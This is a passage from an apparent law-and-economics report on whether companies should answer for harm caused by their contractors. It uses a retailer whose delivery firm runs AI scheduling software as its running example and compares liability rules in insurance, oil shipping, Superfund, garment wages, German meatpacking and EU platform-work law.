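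Another remedy is compulsory insurance. The delivery firm is unlikely to buy full cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise have to bear. If the law required full cover, an insurer that could see which tool the firm used would charge about $100,000 a year with the cheaper tool and $20,000 with the safer one, before its own costs and profit. The firm would then buy the safer tool for the same reason that a retailer with its own vans would.

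An insurer that could not tell which tool the delivery firm used would have to charge the same premium either way, so the safer tool would save the firm nothing. Insurance could even make some firms less careful. Without insurance, a firm with $8 million of its own at stake would buy the safer tool, because its costs would be $76,000 rather than $80,000. Compulsory cover at a single price would remove that reason to buy it. The table shows the yearly costs under each arrangement.

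| Arrangement | Cost with the cheaper tool | Cost with the safer tool | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer runs its own vans | $100,000 | $80,000 | Safer tool |
| Delivery firm with $1 million, uninsured | $10,000 | $62,000 | Cheaper tool |
| Retailer liable for the shortfall (both firms' costs) | $100,000 | $80,000 | Safer tool, if the retailer can check |
| Full insurance priced by tool | $100,000 | $80,000 | Safer tool |
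| Full insurance at a single price | $100,000 | $160,000 | Cheaper tool |

Shavell expected insurers to find it easier to verify a safety device than to monitor behavior. Scheduling software involves both. An insurer can check from an invoice that the delivery firm subscribes to a tool, but not that the firm uses the safe settings. Past claims would help little, because even the cheaper tool causes a serious accident only once a century on average. The insurer might do better to measure the vans' speed, which would let it set a sensible premium without understanding the software.

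The required insurance also has to be large enough. In 1980 Congress set a minimum of $750,000 for most interstate trucking companies. The delivery firm, with that much insurance and $1 million of its own, would still leave more than $8 million of a $10 million loss unpaid.

A government could instead require contractors to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out firms that ought to be in business. A small delivery firm might be willing to pay for the tool and for the $20,000 of harm the firm can be expected to cause each year, even though it has far less than $10 million in assets.

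### Small firms in hazardous industries

These calculations show what a firm would do if it cared only about expected costs. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence that companies actually move dangerous work elsewhere. They studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company has a strong reason and plenty of time to avoid these claims, and a small firm that did the work may no longer exist by the time anyone falls ill.

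Ringleb and Wiggins ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period in which liability rules changed. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes their conclusion that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. That is a large effect for a motive that matters mainly in hazardous work. The evidence is indirect, because the total includes new small firms whether or not a larger company hired them.

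Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found less support for the theory. They compared accidental releases of pollution across American states that introduced strict liability at different times. After allowing for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted strict liability, they found that it made releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, as the theory predicts, but their number did not necessarily grow.

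Brooks also describes a study by James Rebitzer, which found that large petrochemical companies commonly left the safety training and supervision of contract workers to contractors, even though the companies were often better placed to provide both. They did this partly because they were concerned about being treated as the workers' employer. The law on retained control could similarly encourage the retailer to stop asking about schedules.

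### Oil companies after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal limits on liability and let the states set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states placed no limit on corporate liability. Shipping companies and President George H. W. Bush worried that the big oil companies would leave the trade to small operators with few assets and poor ships.

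The opposite seems to have happened. Brooks obtained figures from the US Army Corps of Engineers on crude oil shipped by water within the United States. From 1982 to 1989, about 20 of the largest oil companies carried between 27% and 29% of it themselves. Their share rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and reached about 67% by 1996. The large companies' American tanker shipments rose by 114%, while their shipments in Britain, where the law did not change in the same way, rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

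Brooks argues that a contractor with little money is dangerous to the company that hires it if a court might make that company pay. In the retailer example, suppose the retailer cannot check the tool and is unsure whether a court would make it pay the shortfall. Hiring the delivery firm then costs the two firms $10,000 a year plus $90,000 times the probability that the retailer has to pay. Running the vans itself costs the retailer $80,000, so outsourcing is cheaper if that probability is below about 78%.

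If the possible harm doubles to $20 million, running the vans itself costs the retailer $100,000, and the expected shortfall rises to $190,000. Outsourcing is then cheaper only if the probability that a court holds the retailer liable is below about 47%. But if no court would hold the retailer liable, the greater harm makes outsourcing more attractive, because the in-house cost rises while the delivery firm's cost stays at $10,000.

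This may explain why oil shipping differed from the industries that Ringleb and Wiggins studied. People notice an oil spill immediately, and anyone can soon find out whose oil it was. A worker who develops cancer 20 years after exposure may struggle to identify the small firm responsible, let alone the company that hired it. The retailer's case is probably in between, since the pedestrian knows whose van hit her but may never learn who set the delivery windows.

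The change in oil shipping was large and fast enough to warrant some caution. Congress passed the Act in August 1990, yet the large companies' share of shipments more than doubled that year. Their share of the US tanker fleet stayed at 30% to 32% until 1992 and reached 42% only in 1996. They could have chartered ships instead of owning them, and some may have acted before the law changed. But the jump might also reflect a change in how companies reported their shipments. Brooks found a similar jump with a different list of companies, but used the same records.

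Brooks also accepts that the data cannot separate the effect of larger liability from that of a greater risk of being held liable for a contractor. Wood (2018), in *An Investigation of Liability and the Oil Tanker Market*, comes closer to isolating the second effect by comparing American ports. The federal Act makes ship owners and operators liable, but not cargo owners. Some states extend liability to cargo owners, and Wood finds that tankers owned by the major oil companies are more likely than others to call at ports in those states. This supports Brooks's view that companies bring dangerous work in-house when they would be held liable for a contractor.

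Companies that kept using independent tankers set up expensive inspection programmes. Many also moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, although Exxon denied trying to avoid liability, and Texaco removed its name from its fleet of 31 tankers. The oil companies were therefore doing more of the work themselves while trying to protect their parent companies' assets.

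The Act also tested compulsory insurance. Tanker operators had to prove that they had enough insurance or wealth to pay for a spill, and the required amount rose from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10 million. The shipowners' mutual insurers threatened to refuse to provide the new guarantees, but most operators stayed in the American market. Some used a loophole that let a ship's owner file under the old requirements for another three years if the ship changed operators before the end of 1994. The Coast Guard usually received about 124 applications a month, but it received 615 in December 1994.

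Brooks doubts that compulsory insurance fully solves the problem. Policies have limits and exclusions, and an insurer may dispute the claim, as Lloyd's of London did when Exxon tried to recover some of its clean-up costs. Several states with unlimited liability also asked operators only for the certificate that satisfied federal law, so an operator could meet the requirement and still be unable to pay.

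### When parent companies became harder to sue

If a subsidiary can protect its parent from liability, strengthening that protection should make the subsidiary less careful. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel tested this using a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*.

The case concerned the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), usually called Superfund, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Before 1998, federal appeal courts disagreed about when a parent company was liable as the "operator" of its subsidiary's site. In some regions, the parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In others, it was liable only if it had abused the separation between the two companies. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is an operator only if it runs the polluting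 facility itself. This gave more protection to parents with plants in the regions that had used the broader tests, while little changed elsewhere.

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, estimate that the decision increased subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. They used the Environmental Protection Agency's records of toxic releases from 1994 to 2003, covering 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They looked at ground pollution, which Superfund mainly deals with, and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different regions.

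Plants in the affected regions cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not change noticeably, so they probably polluted more because they spent less on prevention. The effects were strongest among financially weak subsidiaries and parents close to financial distress, as Shavell's theory predicts. Plants without a parent company showed no increase in pollution.

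The size of the increase is open to dispute. In nearly 85% of Akey and Appel's observations, a plant reported no ground pollution from the chemical in question. Because zero has no logarithm, they added one to every figure before taking logs. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that this common method gives estimates that have no natural interpretation and can have the wrong sign. When they re-analysed six published papers on patents and toxic releases using Poisson regression, which can handle zeros directly, the direction of the result changed in three.

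Poisson regression is not always the right correction either. In *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, Capponi and Qu (2025) mention Akey and Appel's study as an example of the older method, but they also find that Poisson regression can perform badly when the data contain many zeros and the outcomes vary much more for some observations than for others. The 5% to 9% estimate therefore deserves less confidence than the conclusion that weaker liability led to less prevention. That conclusion does not depend on the disputed logarithms, because Akey and Appel measured prevention by whether a plant had taken any preventive steps.

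A parent company also has much more power over a subsidiary than the retailer has over the delivery firm, an independent contractor, because the parent can appoint the subsidiary's directors and approve its budget. But there is some evidence that weaker influence can be enough to change a company's behavior. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines a 2008 court decision that exposed the creditors of some bankrupt companies to clean-up costs. After the decision, companies close to bankruptcy reduced their emissions of the chemicals involved. Their creditors did not run the plants, but they could make borrowing more expensive, just as the retailer can change what it pays for deliveries.

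### Superfund and companies that arrange for disposal

Superfund also applies to companies that never owned or operated the polluted site. Anyone who "arranged for disposal" of their hazardous waste can be liable for the clean-up. A factory that hires a contractor to take away its drums of waste may have to pay if the contractor dumps them, even if the factory wasn't careless.

Under the independent-contractor rule, a factory could normally blame its contractor, but Congress closed off that defence. A company can escape liability by proving that a third party alone caused the pollution, but generally not if it had a contractual relationship with that party, "directly or indirectly". A factory therefore generally can't escape liability by hiring a contractor that hires a subcontractor. It can make the contractor promise to reimburse it, but it remains liable to the government.

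In *United States v. Monsanto* (1988), a federal appeal court held several companies jointly and severally liable for a South Carolina site where a contractor had mishandled waste. The government did not have to prove whose drums had leaked, only that each company had sent waste there and that the site contained hazardous substances of the same kind. This rule matters because many polluters cannot pay. According to Akey and Appel, an average clean-up costs $43 million, and the government has brought claims of more than $2 billion each against three companies that filed for bankruptcy. It recovered only a fraction of that money.

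The Supreme Court limited this liability in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant, a farm-chemicals distributor in Arvin, California, bought pesticides from Shell. Shell knew that some of the pesticide spilled during deliveries and transfers between tanks. The distributor became insolvent, and by 1998 the federal and state governments had spent more than $8 million on the site.

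The justices held that Shell had not arranged for disposal. A company is liable as an arranger only if it takes "intentional steps to dispose of a hazardous substance". Shell had intended to sell a useful product, and knowing about the spills was not enough to make it liable. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Shell had controlled how the deliveries took place and knew that they routinely caused spills. The court also held that two railways, which had leased some of the land to the distributor, were liable for only 9% of the cost. Taxpayers had to cover most of the rest.

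The majority treated Shell's safety efforts as evidence in its favour. Shell had given distributors safety manuals, offered discounts to those that improved their equipment and later required inspections. Under negligence law, similar efforts can count against a company. Brooks cites a 1972 case in Washington State in which safety manuals helped show that Standard Oil controlled a contractor's training and could be liable for the contractor's negligence. A liability rule based on intention is much less likely to discourage supervision, but it also shields a company from liability when it knows its contractor is causing harm.

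### The EU rule on waste producers

Under Article 15 of the EU's Waste Framework Directive (2008), a company that gives its waste to a contractor for preliminary treatment generally remains responsible for making sure that the waste is fully recovered or disposed of. National governments can decide when the original producer is responsible for the whole chain and when it can share or delegate that responsibility, so its liability depends a good deal on national law.

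Superfund mostly assigns the cost of a site after the pollution has happened, whereas the European rule gives the producer a continuing duty to see that the treatment is finished. That duty gives the producer a reason to check on the contractor before anything goes wrong.

European law can treat a company as a producer of waste that it did not set out to create. The tanker Erika sank off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying heavy fuel oil that a Total company had sold to an Italian buyer. The French town of Mesquer sued Total companies for the cost of cleaning its coast. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice held that fuel oil becomes waste when it spills and mixes with seawater. It added that a national court could treat the seller that chartered the ship as a producer of that waste if the seller had contributed to the risk of the spill, particularly through its choice of ship.

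Shell and Total had each sold a useful product, and neither wanted it to spill. The American court asked what the seller intended, while the European court asked whether the seller had contributed to the risk. The European test would help the pedestrian more, because the retailer's tight delivery windows and fines contributed to the risk whether or not the retailer wanted anyone to speed.

French courts fined Total €375,000 for carelessness in vetting the Erika, and in 2012 France's highest court upheld the conviction and also held the company liable for damages. Because Total had adopted its vetting system voluntarily, the case may worry a principal that is considering checking its contractors' AI tools.

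| Case | Who chose the method | Who has the duty | What the principal still answers for | Who pays in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US factory hires a waste contractor | Usually the contractor | The factory, the contractor and others connected to the site | The clean-up | Whoever is solvent, then taxpayers |
| Shell sells pesticide to a distributor | Shell chose bulk delivery, the distributor ran the site | The distributor and the landowners | Nothing as an arranger | The railways paid 9%, taxpayers most of the rest |
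| Oil company hires a tanker in the US | The tanker operator | The ship's owner and operator | Nothing as cargo owner under the federal Act, but often liable under state law | The ship's insurer, then a federal fund |
| EU company hands over its waste | Usually the contractor | The producer and later holders of the waste | Full disposal or recovery, unless national law says otherwise | The producer or a later holder |

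### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Waste law shows that a legislature can hold a principal liable for methods it did not choose. A factory can be liable without knowing whether its contractor buried the drums of waste or tipped them into a river. Waste and AI also share an economic problem, since a contractor with few assets can charge less when other people bear the cost of its accidents.

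But the factory creates the waste and knows it is dangerous before it hires anyone, whereas the retailer hands over parcels of shoes. The extra danger arises when the delivery firm picks a bad scheduling tool, which the retailer may never have heard of. Making the retailer pay is therefore harder to justify on the principle that polluters should pay for their pollution. The retailer's position is closer to Shell's than to the factory's, and it would almost certainly escape liability under the test in Burlington Northern. Even a retailer that knew the schedules encouraged speeding could say it intended only to deliver shoes.

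Waste is also easier to trace than a scheduling tool's decisions. Chemicals can stay in the soil for decades, and American law requires hazardous waste to be documented from the factory to the disposal site. A scheduling tool may have changed several times before the pedestrian's lawyer asks about it, and the old schedules may no longer exist.

The comparison works better if the law treats the deliveries as the hazard. The retailer knows it is putting vans on the road, even if it knows nothing about the software that directs them. A duty based on the deliveries would apply whether the contractor used AI, a human dispatcher or a paper map, just as Superfund applies however the contractor got rid of the drums. But such a rule would reach far beyond AI, making many companies liable for ordinary road accidents that the law now leaves to their contractors.

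A more limited version could follow Florida's law on oil spills, which makes the owner of the cargo liable for clean-up costs that the ship's owner or operator does not pay, unless the ship meets the state's financial security requirements. Under a similar rule, the retailer would be liable for the shortfall only if it hired a delivery firm without enough insurance. The retailer would have to check an insurance certificate, which is much easier than assessing scheduling software, and the insurer would have a reason to find out about the tool. If the insurer charged every delivery firm the same premium, though, victims would receive compensation but the safer tool would still cost $60,000 a year and save the delivery firm nothing.

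## Liability for subcontracted labour in garments and meatpacking

A company can save money by hiring a contractor that underpays its workers, and if the workers sue, the contractor may close without paying them. The sums are far smaller than the cost of an oil spill, but the incentive recurs every week. Legislatures have tried to make the company at the top of the contracting chain pay instead, and Germany has banned such outsourcing in meatpacking.

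### The fissured workplace

The economist David Weil, who ran the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division under President Obama, calls the result of this outsourcing the fissured workplace. For much of the twentieth century, large American companies directly employed most of the people who made their products or served their customers. Weil, quoted by the labour lawyer Matthew Finkin, describes how market leaders then "actively shed" employment and moved it to a complicated network of smaller businesses. The person who cleans a hotel room or packs a box may now work for a contractor, a staffing agency or a franchisee.

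The lead firm no longer employs the workers but keeps much of its control over the work. It can push down the price because many contractors want the job. It sets standards, such as the number of stitches in a hem or the hour by which a parcel must arrive, and monitors whether the contractor meets them. A paper that Weil co-wrote similarly describes app-based platforms as specifying how workers should behave and watching the results closely, while classifying those workers as independent contractors without an employee's rights.

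Avoiding liability is only one reason companies outsource work. Some contractors are better at a specialised job. Weil also points out that a large company finds it hard to pay its cleaners much less than its other staff, because people in the same building compare their wages. If it hires a cleaning firm, it pays for the service and no longer sets the cleaners' wages. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Domestic Outsourcing Lets Companies Avoid Worker Protections* (2026) puts more of the blame on American law, which it says encourages companies to outsource.

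The price matters because contractors often have very thin margins. Suppose a sewing shop earns $5 a shirt and each worker sews four shirts an hour, bringing in $20. The shop pays the worker the $17 minimum wage and spends another $2.50 on rent, machines and payroll taxes, which leaves 50 cents. If the brand cuts its price by 5%, to $4.75, the shop takes in $19 and loses 50 cents an hour. It cannot renegotiate the rent that week, and its workers may already be sewing as fast as they can. Paying them $16, below the legal minimum, would restore the old profit. The brand never asked the shop to break the law and may not know what it pays its workers.

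Competition between contractors makes this more likely. Faire Mobilität, a union-backed advice service for migrant workers in Germany, describes meat industry subcontractors that worked for the same client and undercut one another, which lowered pay and worsened working conditions and workers' housing.

The retailer's delivery firm is under similar pressure, but it can cut the time drivers have for each delivery as well as their wages. If the retailer starts paying less per parcel, a scheduling tool that fits ten more deliveries into each shift may look like the easiest way to stay in business.

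### California's wage guarantees

In 1999 California made garment manufacturers guarantee the minimum wage and overtime that their contractors owed. According to a 2020 California bill that did not pass, the guarantee was supposed to cover whoever contracted to have the garments made. Some brands avoided it by ordering finished shirts from a supplier, which hired the sewing shop, and then saying that they were not manufacturers. The guarantee then stopped at the supplier, which, like the sewing shop, might have had little money.

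The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 62* (2021) extended liability to brands from January 2022. According to California Globe, the new category of "brand guarantor" includes anyone who contracts for garments to be made, even by licensing a brand name, whether the other party does the sewing or hires subcontractors. A brand can therefore no longer avoid liability by adding a layer of subcontracting. According to Ropes & Gray's *California Adopts Garment Worker Protection Act Creating New Obligations for Manufacturers* (2021), the law also banned piecework pay, and the state had roughly 45,000 garment workers at the time.

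Brands, manufacturers and contractors are now jointly and severally liable for the unpaid wages. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Garment Worker Protection Act Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that a business can be liable even if it is not the worker's employer. A brand is liable even if it is not at fault. If a shop in Los Angeles owes a worker $12,000 and closes, the brand has to pay her even if it offered the shop a fair price and inspected it every month. The brand could try to recover the money from the shop, but it will get nothing if the shop has no assets it can collect.

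The law also makes it easier for the worker to identify the brand. If she gives the state Labor Commissioner a label from the clothes she sewed, the commissioner can presume that the brand is liable. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, objected that a company could be presumed liable for a worker's entire claim on the basis of a single garment. It preferred enforcing existing law better and teaching workers more about their rights.

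The objection has some force, because a woman who sewed for six brands might offer as evidence a single label, from a brand that supplied only two weeks of her work. But that brand can rebut the presumption with its order records, while she probably never saw a contract. Without the presumption, she would have to work out which firm was at the top of the chain before any firm had to respond to her claim.

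A broader California law, Labor Code section 2810.3, has applied since 2015. A "client employer" that gets workers from a labour contractor shares responsibility for their wages and workers' compensation insurance, again regardless of fault. The work must be part of the client's usual business and take place on its premises or worksite. The law exempts clients with fewer than 25 workers in total and those using five or fewer supplied workers at a time.

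If the retailer staffed its warehouse through an agency, it would probably be liable for the packers' unpaid wages. It would not be liable for the delivery drivers' wages, because the drivers work on the road and the section exempts a client that merely uses a licensed motor carrier to ship freight. The legislature extended liability to outsourced work that resembles ordinary employment, but not to most purchases of outside services, which most of the harder AI cases involve.

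### Stopping goods made by underpaid workers

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 bars anyone from shipping or selling goods across state lines if the workers who made them received less than the federal minimum wage or the overtime they were due. Officials call these "hot goods", and the Labor Department can ask a federal court to stop the shipment.

This rule applies to whoever has the goods, even if they employed none of the workers. In *Citicorp Industrial Credit v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court applied it to a lender that had taken over a clothing maker's stock after the maker failed to pay its staff. The lender had not caused the violation, but the court did not want goods made by underpaid workers competing with those of law-abiding companies. Fault matters mainly for buyers, who have a defense if they paid for the goods in good faith, relied on the producer's written assurance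 that it had obeyed the law, and did not know of any violation.

The department gets its bargaining power from the value of the delayed goods. Suppose a shop owes $15,000 in wages on a $300,000 order of spring dresses. The manufacturer that ordered them will usually pay the $15,000 rather than deliver the dresses in June. This pressure can also make a company pay a claim it would otherwise have contested. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon set aside settlements with blueberry growers because the department had obtained them by threatening to hold up fruit that could have rotted before a hearing.

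From 1996 the department used the same pressure to obtain a longer-term commitment. Manufacturers that wanted their goods released agreed to monitor all their contractors, and the stricter agreements required them to review payrolls and make unannounced visits. The agreements applied the idea that lead firms should supervise employment standards as closely as they supervise quality, which is behind many of Weil's recommendations, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Fissured Workplace*.

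In *Improving Labor Standards in the Apparel Industry*, Weil tested the agreements using a survey of randomly chosen contractors. Stringent monitoring was associated with significant reductions in three measures of minimum-wage violations: whether a contractor underpaid anyone, how many workers it underpaid, and how much it owed them. The estimates controlled for other influences on compliance, such as contractor size and worker skill. *Regulating Labour Standards via Supply Chains* (Weil and Mallo, 2007) found similar results over time and in two separate markets.

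The survey used a random sample of contractors, but monitoring was not randomly assigned. Manufacturers that agreed to strict monitoring may also have dropped their worst contractors or paid higher prices, which could explain some of the improvement. The contrast between strict and weaker monitoring is still useful evidence, because a contractor could have promised in writing to obey the law without changing its practices.

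The results are also not evidence that companies can be left to police themselves, since the American manufacturers monitored their contractors because the government could stop their next shipment. *A Review of Private Regulation* (Esbenshade, 2018) concludes from research on the global garment industry that voluntary codes and private monitoring cannot replace state enforcement or workers' own organising.

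### Germany's ban on subcontracting in meatpacking

German slaughterhouses had outsourced even their main work. At some plants inspected in North Rhine-Westphalia, subcontractors employed the entire workforce, according to the German legal magazine Forum Recht. Covid-19 outbreaks at several plants in 2020 drew public attention to these workers' conditions and housing. After earlier measures had failed to end the abuses, the government proposed banning both subcontracting and agency work, according to a research paper by the Bundestag (2020).

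Since January 2021, German meat companies have had to use their own employees for slaughtering, cutting up and processing meat. Small craft butchers are exempt. Agency work was allowed within tight limits until April 2024, when it was banned too. To stop companies from avoiding the rules by dividing a plant between several owners, the law also requires a single business to run it. A company that uses outside workers for this core work breaks the law even if it pays them properly, and it can hardly claim not to know whom it employs.

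Meat companies argued that they needed flexibility, and some asked the Federal Constitutional Court to suspend the ban. The court refused, giving more weight to protecting the workers. Forum Recht doubts the flexibility argument because companies had used subcontractors permanently and for most of their staff, not just for busy weeks.

The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2025), a research foundation linked to the German trade unions, studied the industry four years after the ban. It found that plant managers had become responsible for legal labour standards, whereas violations had mostly gone unpunished before. Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, had grown with the directly employed workforce and had more members who could check conditions full-time. Inspectors found it much easier to enforce the law because they could see who employed whom.

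Unions campaigned for the ban, so a union-linked foundation is not a neutral judge of it. But the larger works councils and the clearer line of responsibility are fairly direct results of companies employing their own workers. The ban does not by itself raise pay, because a company can employ everyone directly on the minimum wage. It also covers only core work, so a plant can still hire an outside firm to clean its machines at night.

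The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does the principal's fault matter? | How a firm might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's garment law | Brands, manufacturers and contractors | Unpaid wages | No | Have the clothes made elsewhere |
| California's client-employer law | Firms using supplied workers in their usual business | Unpaid wages or missing workers' compensation cover | No | Move the work off its premises |
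| US hot-goods rule | Most firms that ship or sell the goods | Underpaid work on the goods | Only for a buyer's good-faith defence | Get a written assurance and know of no violation |
| Germany's meatpacking ban | The company running the plant | Using outsiders for core work | Not for the duty to hire directly | Outsource only non-core work |

A ban like Germany's would solve the pedestrian's problem, because the retailer would employ the driver and be vicariously liable for the accident. It would also force all shoe shops to run their own vans, even those that need one only twice a week. The case for a ban was much stronger in slaughterhouses, where outsourced workers did the plant's main job inside its own building.

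### Couriers who work for a platform's subcontractor

Delivery platforms usually keep control of the software and outsource the employment. A subcontractor may employ the courier, but the platform still assigns her each order and sets the pay for it through its app. In the retailer's case, the delivery firm both employs the drivers and runs the scheduling tool.

Germany has many couriers in this position. *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices in Germany's Location-Based Platforms*, a March 2026 article based on the Fairwork project's research, reports that Uber Eats has used only subcontractors there since 2021. Wolt replaced couriers it employed with subcontracted ones, and Lieferando began to do the same in May 2025. Some subcontractors hire further subcontractors. The article describes couriers working up to 15 hours a day and being paid per delivery, with nothing for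 waiting time, so they often earn less than the minimum wage. Some subcontractors declare a courier's work only as a "mini-job", for which pay is limited to €603 a month, and pay the rest in cash. Couriers often do not know which company employs them.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), does more for a courier whom the platform calls self-employed than for one who already has an employment contract with a subcontractor she cannot find. Under Article 5, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that the platform employs her, and the platform has to prove otherwise.

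Article 3 covers her situation. It applies to any "intermediary" that has contracts with both the platform and the worker, or that is part of a subcontracting chain between them. EU countries must ensure that people who work through an intermediary have the same level of protection under the directive as those who contract with the platform directly. The measures must include joint and several liability "where appropriate", but the directive does not explain when that is.

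Sanders (2025), in *Article 3 in the platform work directive on intermediaries*, calls Article 3 possibly the most ambiguous provision in the directive and asks whether it requires joint liability or joint employment. If a subcontractor owed a courier €3,000 and then dismissed her for complaining, joint liability would require the platform to pay the debt. Joint employment would also make the platform her employer, so she could contest the dismissal against it and perhaps get her job back. Sanders thinks that, at the very least, Article 5's presumption should apply to intermediaries and the rules on automated management should directly protect everyone in the chain.

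Those rules put most of the duties on the platform:

- It may not use its systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about her when she is not working or offering to work.
- It must tell her which automated systems it uses, what main factors they take into account and how her behaviour affects their decisions.
- A human being must decide whether to suspend her or close her account, and she can ask for an explanation and a review, with a written reply within two weeks.
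- If she is an employee, the platform must assess the risks that its systems pose to her health and safety, and must not use them in ways that put her under undue pressure.

Regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of data protection under most of these rules. Each country sets its own penalties for breaches of the health and safety rule.

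An operator-based rule works well here because the principal is also the operator, so a platform cannot claim to be unaware of its own app. The rule is harder to apply when a subcontractor adds its own tool, for example to assign Friday evening shifts to couriers. The directive places its duties on "digital labour platforms", and the subcontractor may not be one. Article 3 still entitles the courier to equal protection, so national law should make either the platform or the subcontractor responsible for that tool. If it only repeats Article 3, each may claim that the other is responsible.

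Regulators will also have trouble identifying firms further down the chain. Article 17 requires a platform to name the intermediaries it has contracts with, which would not necessarily reveal a subcontractor's subcontractor. The European Commission must review the directive by December 2029, with particular attention to intermediaries.

The retailer would almost certainly not count as a platform, because a platform must organise people's work as an essential part of its service. Its delivery firm might count if customers book deliveries online and software assigns the jobs, but the directive distinguishes platforms from traditional transport dispatch. Even if the firm counted, the ban on undue pressure protects the driver, and a pedestrian would benefit only if the driver drove more slowly as a result.

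### Late national laws and the Quality Jobs Act

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four were late. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as countries that had done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging by the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

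The delay matters in practice because a directive normally binds governments, not private companies. A courier in Berlin cannot yet rely on Article 3 alone to sue a platform, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The Commission urged governments on deadline day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over an earlier directive.

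Germany is considering two ways to apply Article 3, one of which is to extend the liability for subcontractors that already exists in construction, meat and parcel delivery. This liability makes a company responsible for minimum wages and social security contributions that its subcontractors fail to pay. According to the Fairwork-based article, extending it would probably not be enough, because couriers would still have to report violations and local authorities may lack the staff to investigate them.

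The alternative is to copy the meatpacking ban. The labour minister, Bärbel Bas, told reporters that requiring platforms to employ couriers directly was the "only chance" of more transparency, according to heise online's *Criminal allegations*. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has made a similar suggestion, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports it. A delivery platform resembles a slaughterhouse more than a shoe shop, because delivering food is its main business. These proposals largely leave out ride-hailing, where platforms also rely on subcontractors.

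The Commission is preparing wider rules in a Quality Jobs Act, which is supposed to include a chapter on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and assess workers. Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped to see the act adopted in early December 2026. The Commission had not published the proposal by 1 December, when 800 workers demonstrated in Brussels. Three union federations, including the European construction workers' federation EFBWW, want the act to limit subcontracting and make every company in a chain fully liable. It is unclear whether the Commission will include either measure.

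Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, want the act to keep employers responsible for software they buy from vendors. They also want risk assessments and independent human review for workers outside the platform economy, where existing EU law leaves gaps. Keeping employers responsible would stop the delivery firm from blaming its scheduling vendor, but the retailer would still owe nothing because it does not employ the drivers. The unions' proposal for liability along the subcontracting chain could make the retailer liable too, but it would not help the pedestrian if it covered only wages.

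### How far wage rules fit harm from AI

Wage guarantees already cover one kind of AI harm. If an app doesn't count a courier's waiting time and her pay falls below the minimum wage, a company that guarantees her wages has to make up the difference. A court can work out what she is owed from her hours and pay, without examining the algorithm or deciding who chose it.

An employer owes wages for every hour worked, so a brand can estimate in advance what it might have to pay. If an order takes 2,000 hours of sewing at a minimum wage of $17, the basic wages on it cannot exceed $34,000. Other harms are much harder to predict. The retailer has no comparable limit, because a single accident could cost many times what its delivery contract is worth. A guarantee against such losses would work more like insurance, and small principals might not be able to afford it.

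Wage violations are also easier to detect than harm from AI tools. A garment worker knows roughly how long she worked and what she received, and she can bring in a label to show which brand she sewed for. A job applicant rejected by a ranking tool may not know that the tool existed. Inspectors who visit a sewing shop can find underpayment in that week's payroll, which let Weil compare contractors under different kinds of monitoring. Serious accidents are too rare for a similar comparison to show which delivery firms have the safer tool.

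A principal can sometimes check something easier to measure. A clothing brand can work out whether the price it pays per shirt covers the minimum wage, and a retailer can do a similar calculation for delivery times. If a van has 120 drops and each takes at least five minutes, including the driving, the route takes at least ten hours. A retailer that expects the driver to finish in eight can see, without understanding the software, that he will have to speed or skip his breaks. But the retailer can do this only because it knows how long a drop takes, and it has no similar figure for how many older applicants a fair ranking tool would reject.

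## Proposed duties along the AI supply chain

Most proposals for dividing responsibility for AI start with the companies that build or run it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI, partly because model developers, application builders, deployers and users may all contribute to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the parties in the chain, from the model provider to the human reviewer. Neither list includes a customer that only commissioned the work, as the retailer did.

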